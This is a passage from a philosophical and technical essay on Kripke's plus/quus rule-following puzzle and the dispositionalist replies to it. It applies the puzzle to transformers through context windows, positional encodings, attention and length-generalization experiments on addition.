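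A finite-state machine can still do some multiplication. It can triple any number, for example, because the carry is never more than 2. Muller (1994), in *Some Characterizations of Functions Computable in On-Line Arithmetic*, studies machines that start with the highest digit, which is possible if the notation offers more than one way to write a number. The functions they compute are made up of pieces of the form ax + by + c, where *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed fractions or whole numbers, so they can add *x* and *y* but not multiply them. Minsky and Papert, in *Unrecognizable Sets of Numbers*, show that a finite-state machine cannot even tell which binary numbers are perfect squares, so the length of products isn't the only difficulty.

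### Kripke's lecture on automata

Kripke taught this contrast in a 1984 lecture in Austria, "Lessons on Functionalism and Automata". *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes the lecture from a transcript. Kripke argued against functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, and in particular against the version that compares the mind to a program running on the brain. Unlike in his book on Wittgenstein, he was arguing for his own views.

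Kripke asked what would make part of such a program count as multiplying. A functionalist might answer that it gives the product of any two numbers. Kripke objected that brains have limited storage, so it is more realistic to compare them to finite-state machines, and no program for such a machine gives the product of every pair of numbers. Burgess reports that Kripke spent considerable time explaining how these machines can add and why they can't multiply.

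This objection works for multiplication but not for addition, since the two-state adder gives the sum in every case. Kripke's example in the book is addition, and there he relies instead on the limits to how long the speaker lives and how much she can take in.

### What limits a transformer

The two-state adder has only 200 dispositions, one for each entry in its table, but together they determine the answers to infinitely many sums. So a system with finitely many states can have dispositions for infinitely many sums. The finitude argument's premise that a transformer has dispositions for only finitely many sums depends on its context window, which limits how much of a question the network can receive.

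If no input is longer than some fixed length, a large enough finite-state machine can compute any function on those inputs, including multiplication and quus, because it can have a separate state for each input.

A transformer that reads "a + b =" gets one number after the other, a format in which any finite-state machine fails once the numbers are long enough. This does not prevent the transformer from adding numbers that fit in its window. It can use the whole question each time it produces a token, so it can combine digits from the same column even though they are far apart in the text. Zekri and colleagues treat each possible content of the window as a state, so the model has a different state for every first number that fits, as the proof requires.

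Once the window is full, the model they describe deletes the oldest token to make room for the next. If that token contained the first digits of *a*, two questions that differ only in those digits leave the model in the same state, so it gives the same distribution for both, although the sums are different.

Changing how text reaches the network can remove this limit without changing the network itself. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, keep the text outside the model, as a string that can grow indefinitely. The window starts at the beginning of the string and moves along it one symbol at a time, while the software adds the model's output to the end. They found an instruction that made one of Meta's Llama 4 models carry out all 1,857 rules of a system that can run any program, including one for multiplication. Each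 rule reads two symbols and writes one or two. The model's window is still finite, but it no longer has to hold the whole problem.

Software could show a model one column of digits and the current carry, record the digit the model gives, and pass the new carry on with the next column. A model that answered correctly for all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry could then help to add numbers of any length, with a context window of perhaps a few dozen tokens. Barman and colleagues give their models a similar column rule, but the models have to write out what remains of both numbers at every step, so longer numbers require more text.

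This does not show that the model means addition by "+". In the column arrangement, the software brings the digits together and keeps them in order, so the whole system does the adding rather than the model alone. Lewandowski and colleagues also got untrained networks with random weights to carry out the same 1,857 rules. They trained only two translators, one to turn symbols into inputs for the network and one to turn its outputs back into symbols. The fact that a suitable code lets such a network run an adding program is no reason to say that the network meant addition all along.

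### Which table does the device follow?

The skeptic can accept everything about the two-state adder, because it is an abstract machine and the table that defines it determines which function it computes. He asks what makes it true that a physical device, or a brain, follows this table and not another.

The paired columns rule out Kripke's original quus. The sums 8 + 0 and 68 + 0 start with the same column, but quus requires the machine to write 8 for the first sum and 5 for the second. Other quus-like functions are still possible. For example, a machine could add normally for a million and one columns, counting them as it goes, and then write only zeros. It would give the right sum whenever both numbers have at most a million digits. It would need about two million states, but it would still be a finite-state machine with its own table.

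Suppose that a mechanical adder wears out after a million and one columns and then produces only zeros. Its answers fit the longer table, but they also fit the two-state table if we count the zeros as a breakdown. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012), another account of Kripke's critique, presents it as a corollary of his arguments against dispositionalism. *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, however, claims that the usual definition of physical computation survives his criticisms and need not be circular.

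The skeptic can find a count of columns even in a mechanical adder that has only a two-position part for the carry. The adder's gears wear down a little with every column, and the skeptic can treat the amount of wear as the count. Someone who objects that only the two positions matter has already chosen the two-state table.

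## Idealized dispositions: what the speaker would say with more memory

An adding machine that wears out after a million columns still seems to be an adding machine, and a speaker who dies halfway through a long sum still seems to have meant plus. Dispositionalists try to explain this by describing what the machine or speaker would do without such limits. Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") idealization.

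### A bigger brain and a longer life

The simplest reply to the finitude problem is that, other things being equal, the speaker would give the sum of any two numbers. Kripke considers this reply and, in a passage that Boghossian quotes, tries to spell out what "other things being equal" means. The speaker would answer with the sum if her brain had enough extra matter to grasp the numbers and add them, and if she stayed alive and healthy for long enough.

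Kripke objects that nobody knows what a speaker would say if her brain were given extra matter. It might drive her insane, or it might make her answer by a quus-like rule. He leaves such speculation to "science fiction writers and futurologists".

Kripke also suggests why the reply sounds convincing. We imagine giving the speaker the means to carry out her intentions for numbers that are now too long for her. With those means she will add if she intends to add, but she will quadd if she intends to quadd. The idealized speaker will give sums only if we assume that she means plus, so the idealization cannot explain what makes it true that she means plus.

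Suppose that surgeons could enlarge the speaker's brain in either of two ways, neither of which changes her answers to sums already within her reach. After one operation she gives the sum of any two numbers. After the other she gives 5 whenever a number has more than ten billion digits. The dispositionalist wants to say that the first operation only removes a limit, while the second changes the rule she follows. The circularity charge is that he can't defend this distinction by saying that the first operation preserves what she means by "+", because that is what he set out to explain.

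Boghossian thinks our ignorance of how the enlarged speaker would answer proves less than Kripke suggests. It prevents us from now asserting a version of dispositionalism that depends on her answers, but that version could still be true. Kripke's skeptic also can't easily appeal to this ignorance, since he grants all the facts about the speaker's dispositions. The circularity charge is harder to answer because it concerns which enlarged speaker we should be asking about. In *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, Jackman cites Boghossian and adds that even if a drastically altered successor of the speaker did mean plus, it is unclear what that would have to do with what she means now.

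### Fodor's comparison with gases

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), replied that Kripke's demand would rule out respectable science as well. His example was the ideal gas law:

pV = nRT

Here *p* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its temperature and *R* a constant. The law is exact only for an imaginary gas, and nobody knows what else would be true in a world that contained one. Physicists need to know only that, if there were such a gas, halving its volume at a steady temperature would double its pressure. Fodor thought that psychologists could likewise use laws about people with unlimited memory without knowing everything that would happen to such people.

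This is a good answer to the objection from ignorance. Whether it also answers the circularity charge depends on how physicists arrive at the gas law. They describe particles that take up no room, do not attract one another and lose no energy when they collide. They derive the gas law from this description and the laws of mechanics, so the description doesn't presuppose the law. They can also check that real gases follow the law more closely as the pressure falls, because the molecules are then farther apart and their size and attraction matter less.

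Psychologists can similarly observe that people add longer numbers and make fewer mistakes when they have paper, quiet and plenty of time. But they can only observe this for accessible numbers, where plus agrees with all the quus-like functions that haven't been ruled out. As people improve, their answers therefore come closer to plus and to all of these functions at once.

Physicists face the same kind of choice, since infinitely many other laws agree with the gas law at every pressure anyone will ever measure and diverge from it elsewhere. They can reject these laws because nothing in their description of the particles would produce the divergence. To reject quus in the same way, a psychologist would need a description of how the speaker's brain adds, and that description would have to imply that she would give sums if she had more memory. A law such as "people who mean plus give sums,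 other things being equal" can't replace this description, because it relies on the notion of meaning plus, which the dispositionalist has to explain.

Another difference is that the physicist reaches the ideal gas by leaving out molecular size and attraction, whereas idealizing Kripke's speaker means adding more brain. Physicists also add things when they study what happens as the number of particles grows without limit, but each new particle obeys the same laws as the old ones, and those laws settle how the larger system behaves. Supposing that the speaker has "more brain" doesn't specify how the larger brain would work.

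### Blackburn and the glass on a distant star

Blackburn pointed out that a finite glass has infinitely many possible breakings, and he also proposed a way to extend the speaker's dispositions to inaccessible sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu illustrates his proposal with a glass on Alpha Centauri. An ordinary glass would decay long before it arrived. We can still say it is disposed to break there, because it would break if the dispositions it has on earth could take effect there. By analogy, the speaker's answer for inaccessible numbers is the one she would reach by repeating, often enough, the procedures she is disposed to use.

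Miller and Sultanescu object to the word "procedures". Using a procedure means following a rule, and the skeptic disputes which rule the speaker follows. Without that word, we can say only that the speaker's answers to accessible sums fit both addition and quaddition.

Their other objection extends Boghossian's contrast between the glass and the speaker. The glass keeps its physical make-up on the distant star, but the speaker may need a brain the size of the universe to answer questions about inaccessible numbers. With such a brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to become world champion. In the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they make this point using possible worlds, the ways things might have been. To find out what someone is disposed to do, we consider worlds much like ours, and she doesn't have a brain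 that large in any of them.

However, addition does not require a brain the size of the universe. Someone who has both numbers on paper, one above the other, needs to remember only the carry, like the adder with two states, and can write down the answer as she goes. She would run out of time, because adding two numbers of ten billion digits would take her about 317 years at one column per second. A dispositionalist can therefore leave her brain much as it is and idealize her lifespan and her supply of paper. That is a smaller change, though she would still have to live far longer than any human can.

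### Warren's small steps

Jared Warren develops this idea in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) by building complex dispositions out of simple ones. In column addition, the speaker might be disposed to write 5 and carry 1 when she sees an 8 above a 7. She has one such simple disposition for each of the 200 entries in the two-state adder's table, and another to move on to the next column. Together, these dispositions yield an answer to every sum, including sums she would not live to finish.

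They do not predict what she would actually write, even if she had unlimited time, because rare slips add up over a long sum, just as they do when software draws a model's tokens at random. The complex disposition therefore has to consist of the responses she nearly always gives, without the slips, and Warren needs a way to identify the slips. According to Miller and Sultanescu, he accepts that solving the finitude problem depends on solving the error problem.

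His solution is that meaning depends on what the speaker is stably disposed to answer in the great majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her general cognitive functioning, whether inside her, such as drunkenness, exhaustion or a bad hangover, or outside her, such as mind-bending chemicals in the air. Miller and Sultanescu call her disposition to give sums stable if, as she answers more questions, the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero. Reiland describes stability as getting the same response on checking and rechecking. Both descriptions allow occasional mistakes.

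Miller and Sultanescu object that, on this account, a speaker who answers "125" in a normal situation may mean plus and be right, or mean quus and be wrong. To rule out the second possibility, and similar ones for infinitely many other functions, Warren would have to describe normal situations further. They doubt that he could do so without adding that the speaker means addition, which would make the account circular.

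A defender of Warren could reply that to mean plus is simply to have the disposition he describes. Similarly, being H2O is what makes the liquid in a glass water, even though the statement that the glass contains H2O does not logically rule out that it contains something other than water. Miller and Sultanescu consider this reply in a note and answer that the dispositionalist needs grounds for thinking that his conditions select addition rather than another function. Otherwise, he is presupposing that they do.

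Their objection seems weak against the original quus, because Warren defines clear-headedness without mentioning addition, and a clear-headed speaker says "125". It has more force against quus-like functions that depart from addition only after billions of columns, because by then any human speaker is exhausted or dead, and so not in a normal situation. Warren counts exhaustion as interference, but a skeptic who treats the wear on a machine's gears as a count of columns can treat the speaker's fatigue the same way. Reiland reports a related objection by Andrea Guardo, the "privilege problem", that dispositionalists have no justification for letting only the dispositions without mistakes determine content when the speaker also has dispositions to make mistakes.

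Boghossian raises a different objection to ideal conditions. Rest and quiet help people add, but other creatures might add better in noise and harsh light and on little sleep. His example is Jabba the Hutt, the giant alien from *Star Wars*. If meaning addition were the same as giving sums under conditions ideal for humans, Jabba could not mean addition, which is implausible. Warren can avoid this objection by defining interference relative to each creature's own functioning. But then he needs to describe what it is for Jabba to function normally without appealing to the fact that Jabba gets his sums right.

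### Martin and Heil: real powers that something blocks

In *Rules and Powers* (1998), Martin and Heil treat a disposition as a real feature that a thing has whether or not anything ever triggers it. They can therefore compare the speaker's power to add any two numbers to the fragility of the glass that the sorcerer protects.

Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, distinguish two ways of stopping a disposition. A fink removes the disposition before it can act, as when a sprinkler puts out a fire hot enough to burn down the house. An antidote leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect, as when steel plates drop around the fireplace while the fire keeps burning. Some arithmetic errors fit the second pattern. If a loud noise makes someone forget to carry, she was still following the same rule, but the noise prevented her from applying it correctly.

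But some obstacles are part of the speaker. Handfield and Bird imagine Saul, who has silence, coffee, pencils and paper, and still forgets to carry when he adds 187 and 23. They argue that he cannot have the disposition to answer correctly if what blocks it is a lasting part of him. If the sorcerer built his spell into the glass, so that the glass itself became unbreakable when struck, we would say that the glass is not fragile. They also describe Joon, who is lactose intolerant and mixes an enzyme into his milk to prevent discomfort. He is still lactose intolerant when he drinks it. Jim's body makes the same enzyme, and we would say that he tolerates lactose, not that he is intolerant and has a built-in antidote.

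The speaker's limited memory and lifespan resemble Jim's enzyme more than Joon's. Handfield and Bird mention that Michael Fara disagrees with their general principle and thinks some things have both a disposition and a built-in obstacle to it. Even so, a defender of Martin and Heil would have to explain why we should credit the speaker with a power to add numbers of any size when no human could exercise it in full.

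One of Handfield and Bird's own examples suggests that whether there is a disposition depends on which object we ask about. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but if we count the control rods and the fail-safe mechanism as parts of the same object, that larger object is not. A dispositionalist could therefore attribute the power to add to a part of the speaker, perhaps the part of her brain that deals with single columns, and count her lifespan and the rest of her memory as outside conditions. He would then need a reason to pick out that part, and calling it "the part that adds" would make the account circular again.

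### Jackman: dispositions that already reach inaccessible numbers

Jackman replies to Kripke without assuming that the speaker has a bigger brain or a longer life. He thinks Kripke considered only her dispositions to complete calculations. She has many others that involve "+", and on his view they all help determine what she means. The right interpretation is the one that best fits them all together, so a single disposition can be mistaken. For example, a disposition to call a distant raccoon a "cat" in poor light conflicts with her firmer disposition to call it a "raccoon" when she gets closer.

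Some of these other dispositions concern inaccessible numbers. If she sees two such numbers with "5" below them as their sum, she will say there is a mistake. This rules out the quus function that Kripke proposed in reply to dispositionalism, but not a function that differs from addition by a single digit. If someone asks her to add 1 to an inaccessible number ending in 7, she can replace the 7 with an 8 and ignore everything in front of it.

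She also accepts two equations that mathematicians use to define addition, in which S(y) is the number after *y*:

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Only addition satisfies both equations for all natural numbers. A quus function that gives 5 whenever either number reaches some large threshold *a* violates the second equation. It gives *a* − 1 for 0 and *a* − 1, so the equation requires *a* for 0 and *a*, but the function gives 5. Kripke had replied that the equations are only words, and that the speaker might mean "for all *x* below 57" by "for all *x*". Jackman answers that the speaker's commitment goes beyond saying the words. If we show her values for *x* and *y* that are too long to read to the end, she still accepts the second equation and sees no need to check how large they are.

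Boghossian asks why someone with our dispositions could not mean a function that differs from plus only at numbers too large for us to work with. Jackman replies that such a person would not have our dispositions, because she would have to check how large a number was before accepting an equation containing it.

This reply improves on the others. The speaker looks only at the end of the numeral, so a longer numeral doesn't require more memory or a longer life. If no sheet of paper could hold the numeral, the obstacle is outside her, just as the obstacle is outside the glass that cannot reach Alpha Centauri.

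But the equations settle what "+" means only if "the number after" already has a settled meaning, and the skeptic can still question that. To find the number after one that ends in 9, the speaker has to turn the 9 into a 0 and carry 1 to the next digit. If that digit is also a 9, she carries again, and if the run of nines is long enough, she will die before reaching the end. The skeptic can therefore propose a function that agrees with "the number after" everywhere except at some numerals that end in such a run.

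Jackman calls his reply only a start. It may also rely on semantic notions, because it begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true. W. V. Quine tried to describe holding a sentence true as a kind of behaviour, but Donald Davidson's notion of it arguably already involves meaning.

Jackman adds that a failure here would be less shocking than the skeptic's original challenge. Most of us find it obvious that "plus" does not mean a function that gives 5 for 68 and 57. But nobody can name two numbers they can grasp for which plus and any of the remaining functions differ. Most people don't mind that "red" has no exact boundary, though Jackman concedes that arithmetic seems more precise than colour words, so a failure here would still seem somewhat paradoxical.

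### A dilemma about time

In *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, Guardo (2023) argues that dispositionalism would fail even if a speaker had a disposition for every pair of numbers. He defines a function, grus, as the arithmetical counterpart of grue. In the past, x grus y was x + y, but from now on it is always 5. The skeptic can now question "125" even if people have answered 68 + 57 correctly a thousand times. Kripke says in a footnote that the puzzle does not depend on new sums, since it would arise even for a speaker who had thought of every case in advance.

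Guardo's argument against Martin and Heil and against Warren is a dilemma. The first horn assumes that dispositions involve no dates, so the speaker is simply disposed to answer "125" to 68 + 57. If her community had already answered every possible sum, its answers would fit plus and grus equally well. Guardo infers that its dispositions would fit both functions too, because the answers would manifest all those dispositions.

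Suppose that dispositions do involve dates, so that the speaker is already disposed to answer "125" if asked on her fiftieth birthday. Guardo thinks she must then have a state that refers to that day, and the skeptic can ask what makes it refer to her birthday rather than her wedding day.

Both halves of the dilemma are open to doubt. The speaker's past answers do not show everything about a disposition she still has. She is disposed to say "125" to the next person who asks, whereas grus requires "5". A disposition can also involve a date without representing it. A glass will break if somebody drops it next Tuesday, although nothing in the glass refers to Tuesday, and the speaker might likewise be disposed to answer in a certain way on her birthday without representing that day.

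People's dispositions change over time, which causes a related problem for the dispositionalist. A speaker who says "125" at fifty may say "5" at ninety. The dispositionalist will want to attribute the later answer to decline, but to do so he needs to say which changes are decline without appealing to what the speaker means.

### What a non-circular idealization has to supply

A dispositionalist who idealizes the speaker must describe the ideal case without mentioning the result, as a physicist can for gases. The description must avoid words such as "plus", "intend" or "mistake" and be detailed enough to settle how she would answer every sum. Saying that she has "more memory" is not enough, since both operations on her brain provide that.

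The dispositionalist also needs a reason to choose one idealization over the others, and it cannot be that the chosen one makes the speaker give sums. Repeating the parts she already has and changing nothing else might work as a criterion, but there is more than one way to do that with a brain. The same reason would have to explain why fatigue, forgetting and death are limits to remove, while her response to an 8 above a 7 should be kept.

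The idealized speaker's answers must depend on how the actual speaker is now; otherwise they show what some other creature would mean. They must also be sums. If a well-motivated enlargement of her memory made her answer "5" to long addition problems, the dispositionalist would have to accept that she had meant quus all along, or give up the account.

It may be easier to say what "more memory" would mean for a transformer than for a person. Engineers have a complete description of a transformer and choose the length of its context window, but nobody yet has a detailed enough description of how the brain does addition to work out what a person with more memory would say.

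## What removing the limits would mean for a transformer

For a transformer, "more memory" means at least a longer context window. The dispositionalist can say exactly which parts of the network to change and which to keep, but he still has to choose them without mentioning sums.

### Token n + 1

A transformer uses attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, it scores that token and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and averages the tokens' contents using those weights. The components that do this are called attention heads, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. To add two numbers, the heads have to pick out digits by their place, so the network needs information about the order of the tokens, which designers can supply in several ways.

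One way to encode position is to learn a separate vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the window and add it to the vector for the token there. GPT-3 has 2,048 of these position vectors. It has none for position 2,049, so there is no fact about how it would respond to a longer input until someone adds more vectors. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes learned position vectors as "inherently undefined" beyond the training range.

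Spare position vectors don't help a transformer handle longer inputs if training never used them. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained tiny single-head networks on inputs of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token at a fixed distance before the last one. Networks with learned position vectors copied perfectly at those lengths, but their accuracy on longer inputs was about 7%, compared with 5% for guessing. The vectors for later positions had kept their random starting values, or had shrunk towards zero if the training procedure penalized large weights. Accuracy stayed at chance when the researchers repeated the last trained vector or stretched the trained vectors over the longer input.

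The new position vectors could be random, all zeros or copies of the last old one. Each choice leaves the network's behaviour inside the old window unchanged, and nothing about the original network favours one of them. An engineer could even imitate the operation that makes Kripke's speaker quadd. She could give the network one extra number per token, 0 at every old position and 1 at every new one, and add weights that make it answer "5" whenever the extra number is 1 at any position. If the rest of the network ignores the extra number, its answers to shorter questions don't change. This modification makes the network wider as well as its window longer, and the dispositionalist might object to that. However, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that a network with learned position vectors and fixed precision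 generally has to get wider as its window grows.

### Rotary positions and two ways to stretch them

Most current language models use rotary positions instead. A head scores a token by comparing two vectors, and before the comparison the network rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position. Only the difference between the angles affects the score, so what matters is how far apart the two tokens are. The rotation works on pairs of numbers within the vectors. Each pair turns at its own fixed rate θ and contributes this amount to the score:

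r × cos(θ × distance + φ)

Here *r* and φ depend on the contents of the two tokens. The formula has a value for every distance, so a longer window needs no new parameters.

But it soon reaches angles that never occurred in training. Suppose the vectors have 64 pairs, with the rates used in the original version of the method. The fastest pair completes a turn in just over 6 tokens, and the slowest takes about 54,000. If no training text was longer than 4,000 tokens, the slowest pair never turned through more than about 26 degrees. For two tokens 40,000 places apart, it turns through about 265 degrees, and training never adjusted the weights for that. (Another method, ALiBi, lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance. Its formula also continues, into penalties larger than any in training.)

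One way to keep the angles within the trained range is position interpolation, which divides every position by the same number. To stretch a window from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, engineers divide by 4. However, the network then treats two tokens 10 places apart as if they were 2.5 places apart, even in a short question such as "68 + 57 =". This changes its behaviour inside the old window, so engineers usually train it further on long texts to repair the damage.

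A second method changes the base, a number that sets how quickly the rates fall from one pair to the next. A larger base slows every pair except the fastest, which again alters the scores inside the old window. It is also not obvious whether to raise or lower the base. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, cite experiments in which models performed better on long inputs after fine-tuning with either a smaller or a larger base than usual.

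An engineer can set the software to apply either method only to inputs that are too long for the old window, so the answers to shorter questions stay exactly the same. The enlarged network then matches the original wherever we can compare them, but the engineer is still free to choose how it treats longer inputs.

### The same weights with a longer input

The dispositionalist could refuse all these adjustments. Perhaps the most faithful way to enlarge a rotary network is to keep the formula and every weight, and only let in more tokens. Singh and colleagues' experiment gives this view some support. Their rotary networks kept attending to the token at the right distance in every test, because the scores depend only on distance. Accuracy at 48 tokens was still 83% when the target was the second-to-last token.

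The reason it fell at all is that attention spreads out. The weights always add up to 1, so each additional token takes a share. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a limit on how much weight a single token can keep. If the highest and lowest scores differ by δ and there are *m* tokens, then at the usual settings:

largest weight ≤ e^δ / m

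They also prove that δ cannot grow without limit in a transformer if its inputs come from a finite vocabulary and its heads attend to all the tokens, so every attention weight approaches zero as the input grows. When Google's Gemma 2B model read about 4,000 tokens of computer code, the average δ across its heads was 5.69. If a head kept that value with a million tokens, it could give none of them a weight above 0.03%. The largest δ in the model was 14.78. For a head with that value, the formula doesn't limit the weights until the input reaches about 2.6 million tokens, so attention may not spread out until inputs are very long.

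Spreading attention matters for addition because the last digit of a sum depends on only two digits of the question. If the head gives those digits tiny weights, thousands of irrelevant tokens outweigh them in the average. With exact arithmetic, later layers might still detect the digits' small contribution. But with 16-bit numbers, rounding can erase a difference of 0.0003 when the network adds it to a value near 1.

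Rounding also affects the positions themselves. If a head uses only the fastest pair to find a target token, a token *d* places from the target gets a score proportional to cos(*d*), with *d* in radians. For whole numbers, cos(*d*) is exactly 1 only at the target, where *d* = 0. But cos(44) is about 0.99984, which the common 16-bit formats round to 1, so the head can't distinguish the target from a token 44 places away. Using several rates makes such coincidences first occur at greater distances. Jerad and colleagues prove that a rotary head can reliably look back a fixed distance, but only up to an input length that depends on the precision.

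Addition in the usual layout requires looking back further as the numbers get longer. If each digit is one token, the 8 and the 7 in "68 + 57 =" are three places apart, but the final digits of two 100-digit numbers are 101 places apart. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves that a single head that always attends most to one distance can't follow a target whose distance grows with the input. A network with many heads and layers may find the digits in other ways, so the proof doesn't show that such a network can't add.

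The enlargement is simplest to describe for networks that have no position vectors or rotations, because there is nothing to extend. These networks can still make some use of order, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. But at fixed precision, they can recognize only patterns that depend on what has occurred earlier in the text and in what order. As Jerad and colleagues explain, no such network can tell whether the number of tokens is even for strings of every length.

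Extending only the length of the input can give the dispositionalist a definite function, but that function isn't addition. Qiao and colleagues prove that a common design of fixed-precision transformer cannot add correctly at every input length, whatever its weights. To get addition, the dispositionalist has to idealize something besides input length.

### Repairs that agree inside the old window

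Engineers can counteract the spreading of attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that a head can stay focused if the gap between the target's score and the other scores grows with the logarithm of the input length. Huang and colleagues build this growth into the networks they study. Sparse attention instead changes how scores become weights, so that tokens with low scores get zero weight. Veličković and colleagues propose adjusting the sharpness of the weights to each input.

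Suppose a network has a window of 1,000 tokens, and one of its heads scores the target 10 points above every other token. The table gives the weight on the target under three rules.

| Rule for the weights | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 96% | 2% |
| Scores multiplied by ln m / ln 1,000 when m is over 1,000 | 96% | 99.8% |
| Sparse attention | 100% | 100% |

The original rule and the logarithmic one agree for every input in the old window, but they can give different answers for longer inputs. Keeping the original rule requires the smallest change, while the logarithmic one preserves the head's focus. A dispositionalist who says that the head was supposed to focus on one token at every length, and that the spreading is a defect, has already interpreted what the head does.

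### Tasks on which the enlargements converge

For some tasks, a series of enlarged networks settles on a single function. Huang and colleagues prove this for an ideal learner that builds a network for each window length *n*. The learner is given the correct outputs for all inputs of up to n/2 tokens, and it picks a network that reproduces them all and has almost the lowest complexity score among those that do. This score counts layers, heads and digits of precision, and penalizes large weights and attention directed to distant tokens by position alone.

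The theorem applies to functions that a "limit transformer" can compute. A limit transformer is a mathematical device with an infinite window and a finite description, and it uses position only in repeating patterns or to relate nearby tokens. For any such function, there is a window length beyond which the learner's networks are correct over the whole window, including the half that the learner never saw. The proof relies on the complexity score, which leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong one fails on some input, and the learner discards it once it sees inputs of that length.

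Two tasks with this guarantee are deciding whether a string contains at least as many 1s as 0s and checking whether brackets balance. A dispositionalist can describe the enlarged networks for these tasks much as a physicist describes an ideal gas, because one finite algorithm covers strings of every length.

Addition in the usual layout has no such guarantee. A network that adds must be able to copy a number, since x + 0 = x. Huang and colleagues prove that if we cut an input into two halves of N tokens each, a limit transformer needs only about C × log N bits of information about the first half to process the second, where C is a constant. Copying a binary number of N digits takes N bits, which is more than C × log N if the number is long enough. So as the ideal learner builds adding networks for longer windows, the networks must also grow in some other respect, such as depth, precision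 or the size of their weights.

Pairing the digits in columns, as for the two-state adder, doesn't obviously help. Two digits that total 10 or more create a carry, a total of 8 or less cancels any carry received, and a total of 9 passes it on. So there is a carry exactly when the most recent column whose digits did not total 9 had a total of 10 or more. Huang and colleagues study strings with the same pattern and prove that no C-RASP program can recognize them. C-RASP is a simple language for counting and comparing tokens, and limit transformers can run its programs. In their experiments, transformers trained on such strings of up to 50 tokens did not generalize to strings of 101 to 150 tokens.

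The experiments covered 17 simple languages of this sort, and the transformers generalized on the 13 for which the researchers had found a C-RASP program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the approach based on C-RASP the most predictive one its authors know. The approach still relies on strong assumptions, including that the learner fits its examples perfectly, which real training on a sample of texts doesn't guarantee. The theorem covers networks with learned position vectors or none, so it doesn't apply directly to rotary models. It also doesn't give the window length at which the guarantee begins.

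Later work has tried to bound the training length a transformer needs to generalize to longer strings. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) derives this length for networks of one or two layers and finds that it increases with the size of the weights and of the alphabet. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is no general way to calculate it for C-RASP programs, even if we know the maximum size of the program and the learner sees every string up to the training length. Two short programs can therefore agree on all strings up to an enormous length and then diverge, so a quus-like function need not have a long description. The length can be calculated for fixed-precision transformers, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

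Even where the guarantee holds, someone has to choose the function and keep supplying its correct values. Suppose the examples come from a variant of the bracket task in which the answer is always "no" for strings longer than a million tokens. A limit transformer can compute this variant too, so the ideal learner would converge on it. Barman and colleagues also deny that learning from ever longer examples answers Kripke.

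### The argument from rival enlargements

The skeptic can now press the circularity charge with actual designs in place of imaginary brain surgery:

1. Several enlarged networks give the same answers as the original to every question that fits in its window.
2. They give different answers to some longer sums.
3. Nothing about the original network, described without semantic terms, makes one of them the correct enlargement.
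4. So the clause "other things equal" does not select a function.

If the dispositionalist chooses the enlargement that gives sums because it gives sums, he has assumed that the network means plus.

Premise 3 is the one to dispute. Some enlargements are more faithful than others, and the network with a special component for answering "5" seems more contrived than one with rescaled scores. But if we rank enlargements by how little they change the network, we favour leaving the attention rule alone, which gives wrong answers when attention spreads out. Ranking them by how well they keep each head focused might work better, but we would need a reason to preserve focus rather than, say, the exact scores, and that reason couldn't be that addition requires focus. The premise is hard to deny for learned position vectors, because the original network contains nothing about the new positions.

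The dispositionalist's best reply is that engineers already extend context windows. Kripke could dismiss the question of what a speaker with a larger brain would do as science fiction, but anyone with a model's weights can extend its window from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 in several ways and type in sums that didn't fit before. If all the extended models gave the right answers without further training, that would be good evidence that the original model's way of adding did not depend on the size of its window. The dispositionalist could then say that the model's dispositions determine the answer to a sum if all reasonable extensions give the same answer. This would exclude quus functions that depart from addition just beyond the old window.

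The test is fair only if the experimenters choose the extension methods before they see the sums. Otherwise they may discard the methods that give wrong answers, and so use their own knowledge of addition to choose among them. Further training causes a similar problem, because the answers of a model trained on long sums reflect what it learned from the new examples. A scratchpad or a calculator would change the system whose dispositions are in question.

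Agreement among the tested models also extends only to inputs that fit in the longest context window anyone has built, and the skeptic can again choose a quus that differs from addition on longer inputs.

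## Addition beyond the trained length: what the experiments show

A longer context window does little to help a model that can't add reliably within its current one. Many transformers add well up to about the length of the numbers in their training examples and badly beyond it. They lack length generalization, the ability to succeed on inputs longer than any in the training data. Barman and colleagues take such failures as evidence that the models have not learned the rule for addition.

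### One or two digits too many

Barman and colleagues gave extra training to six open language models with up to about seven billion weights. Each model trained on 50,000 sums in the form "372 + 158 =", with addends of up to *n* digits, where *n* ranged from 6 to 30 depending on the model. The researchers then tested each model on 2,000 sums with addends of up to *n* digits, 2,000 with *n* + 1 or *n* + 2 digits, and 2,000 with *n* + 3 or *n* + 4. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, and averaged the results of three training runs.

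| Model | n | Treatment of numbers | Up to n digits | n + 1 or n + 2 | n + 3 or n + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | Plain text | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | Separate digit columns | 99.30% | 59.27% | 1.47% |
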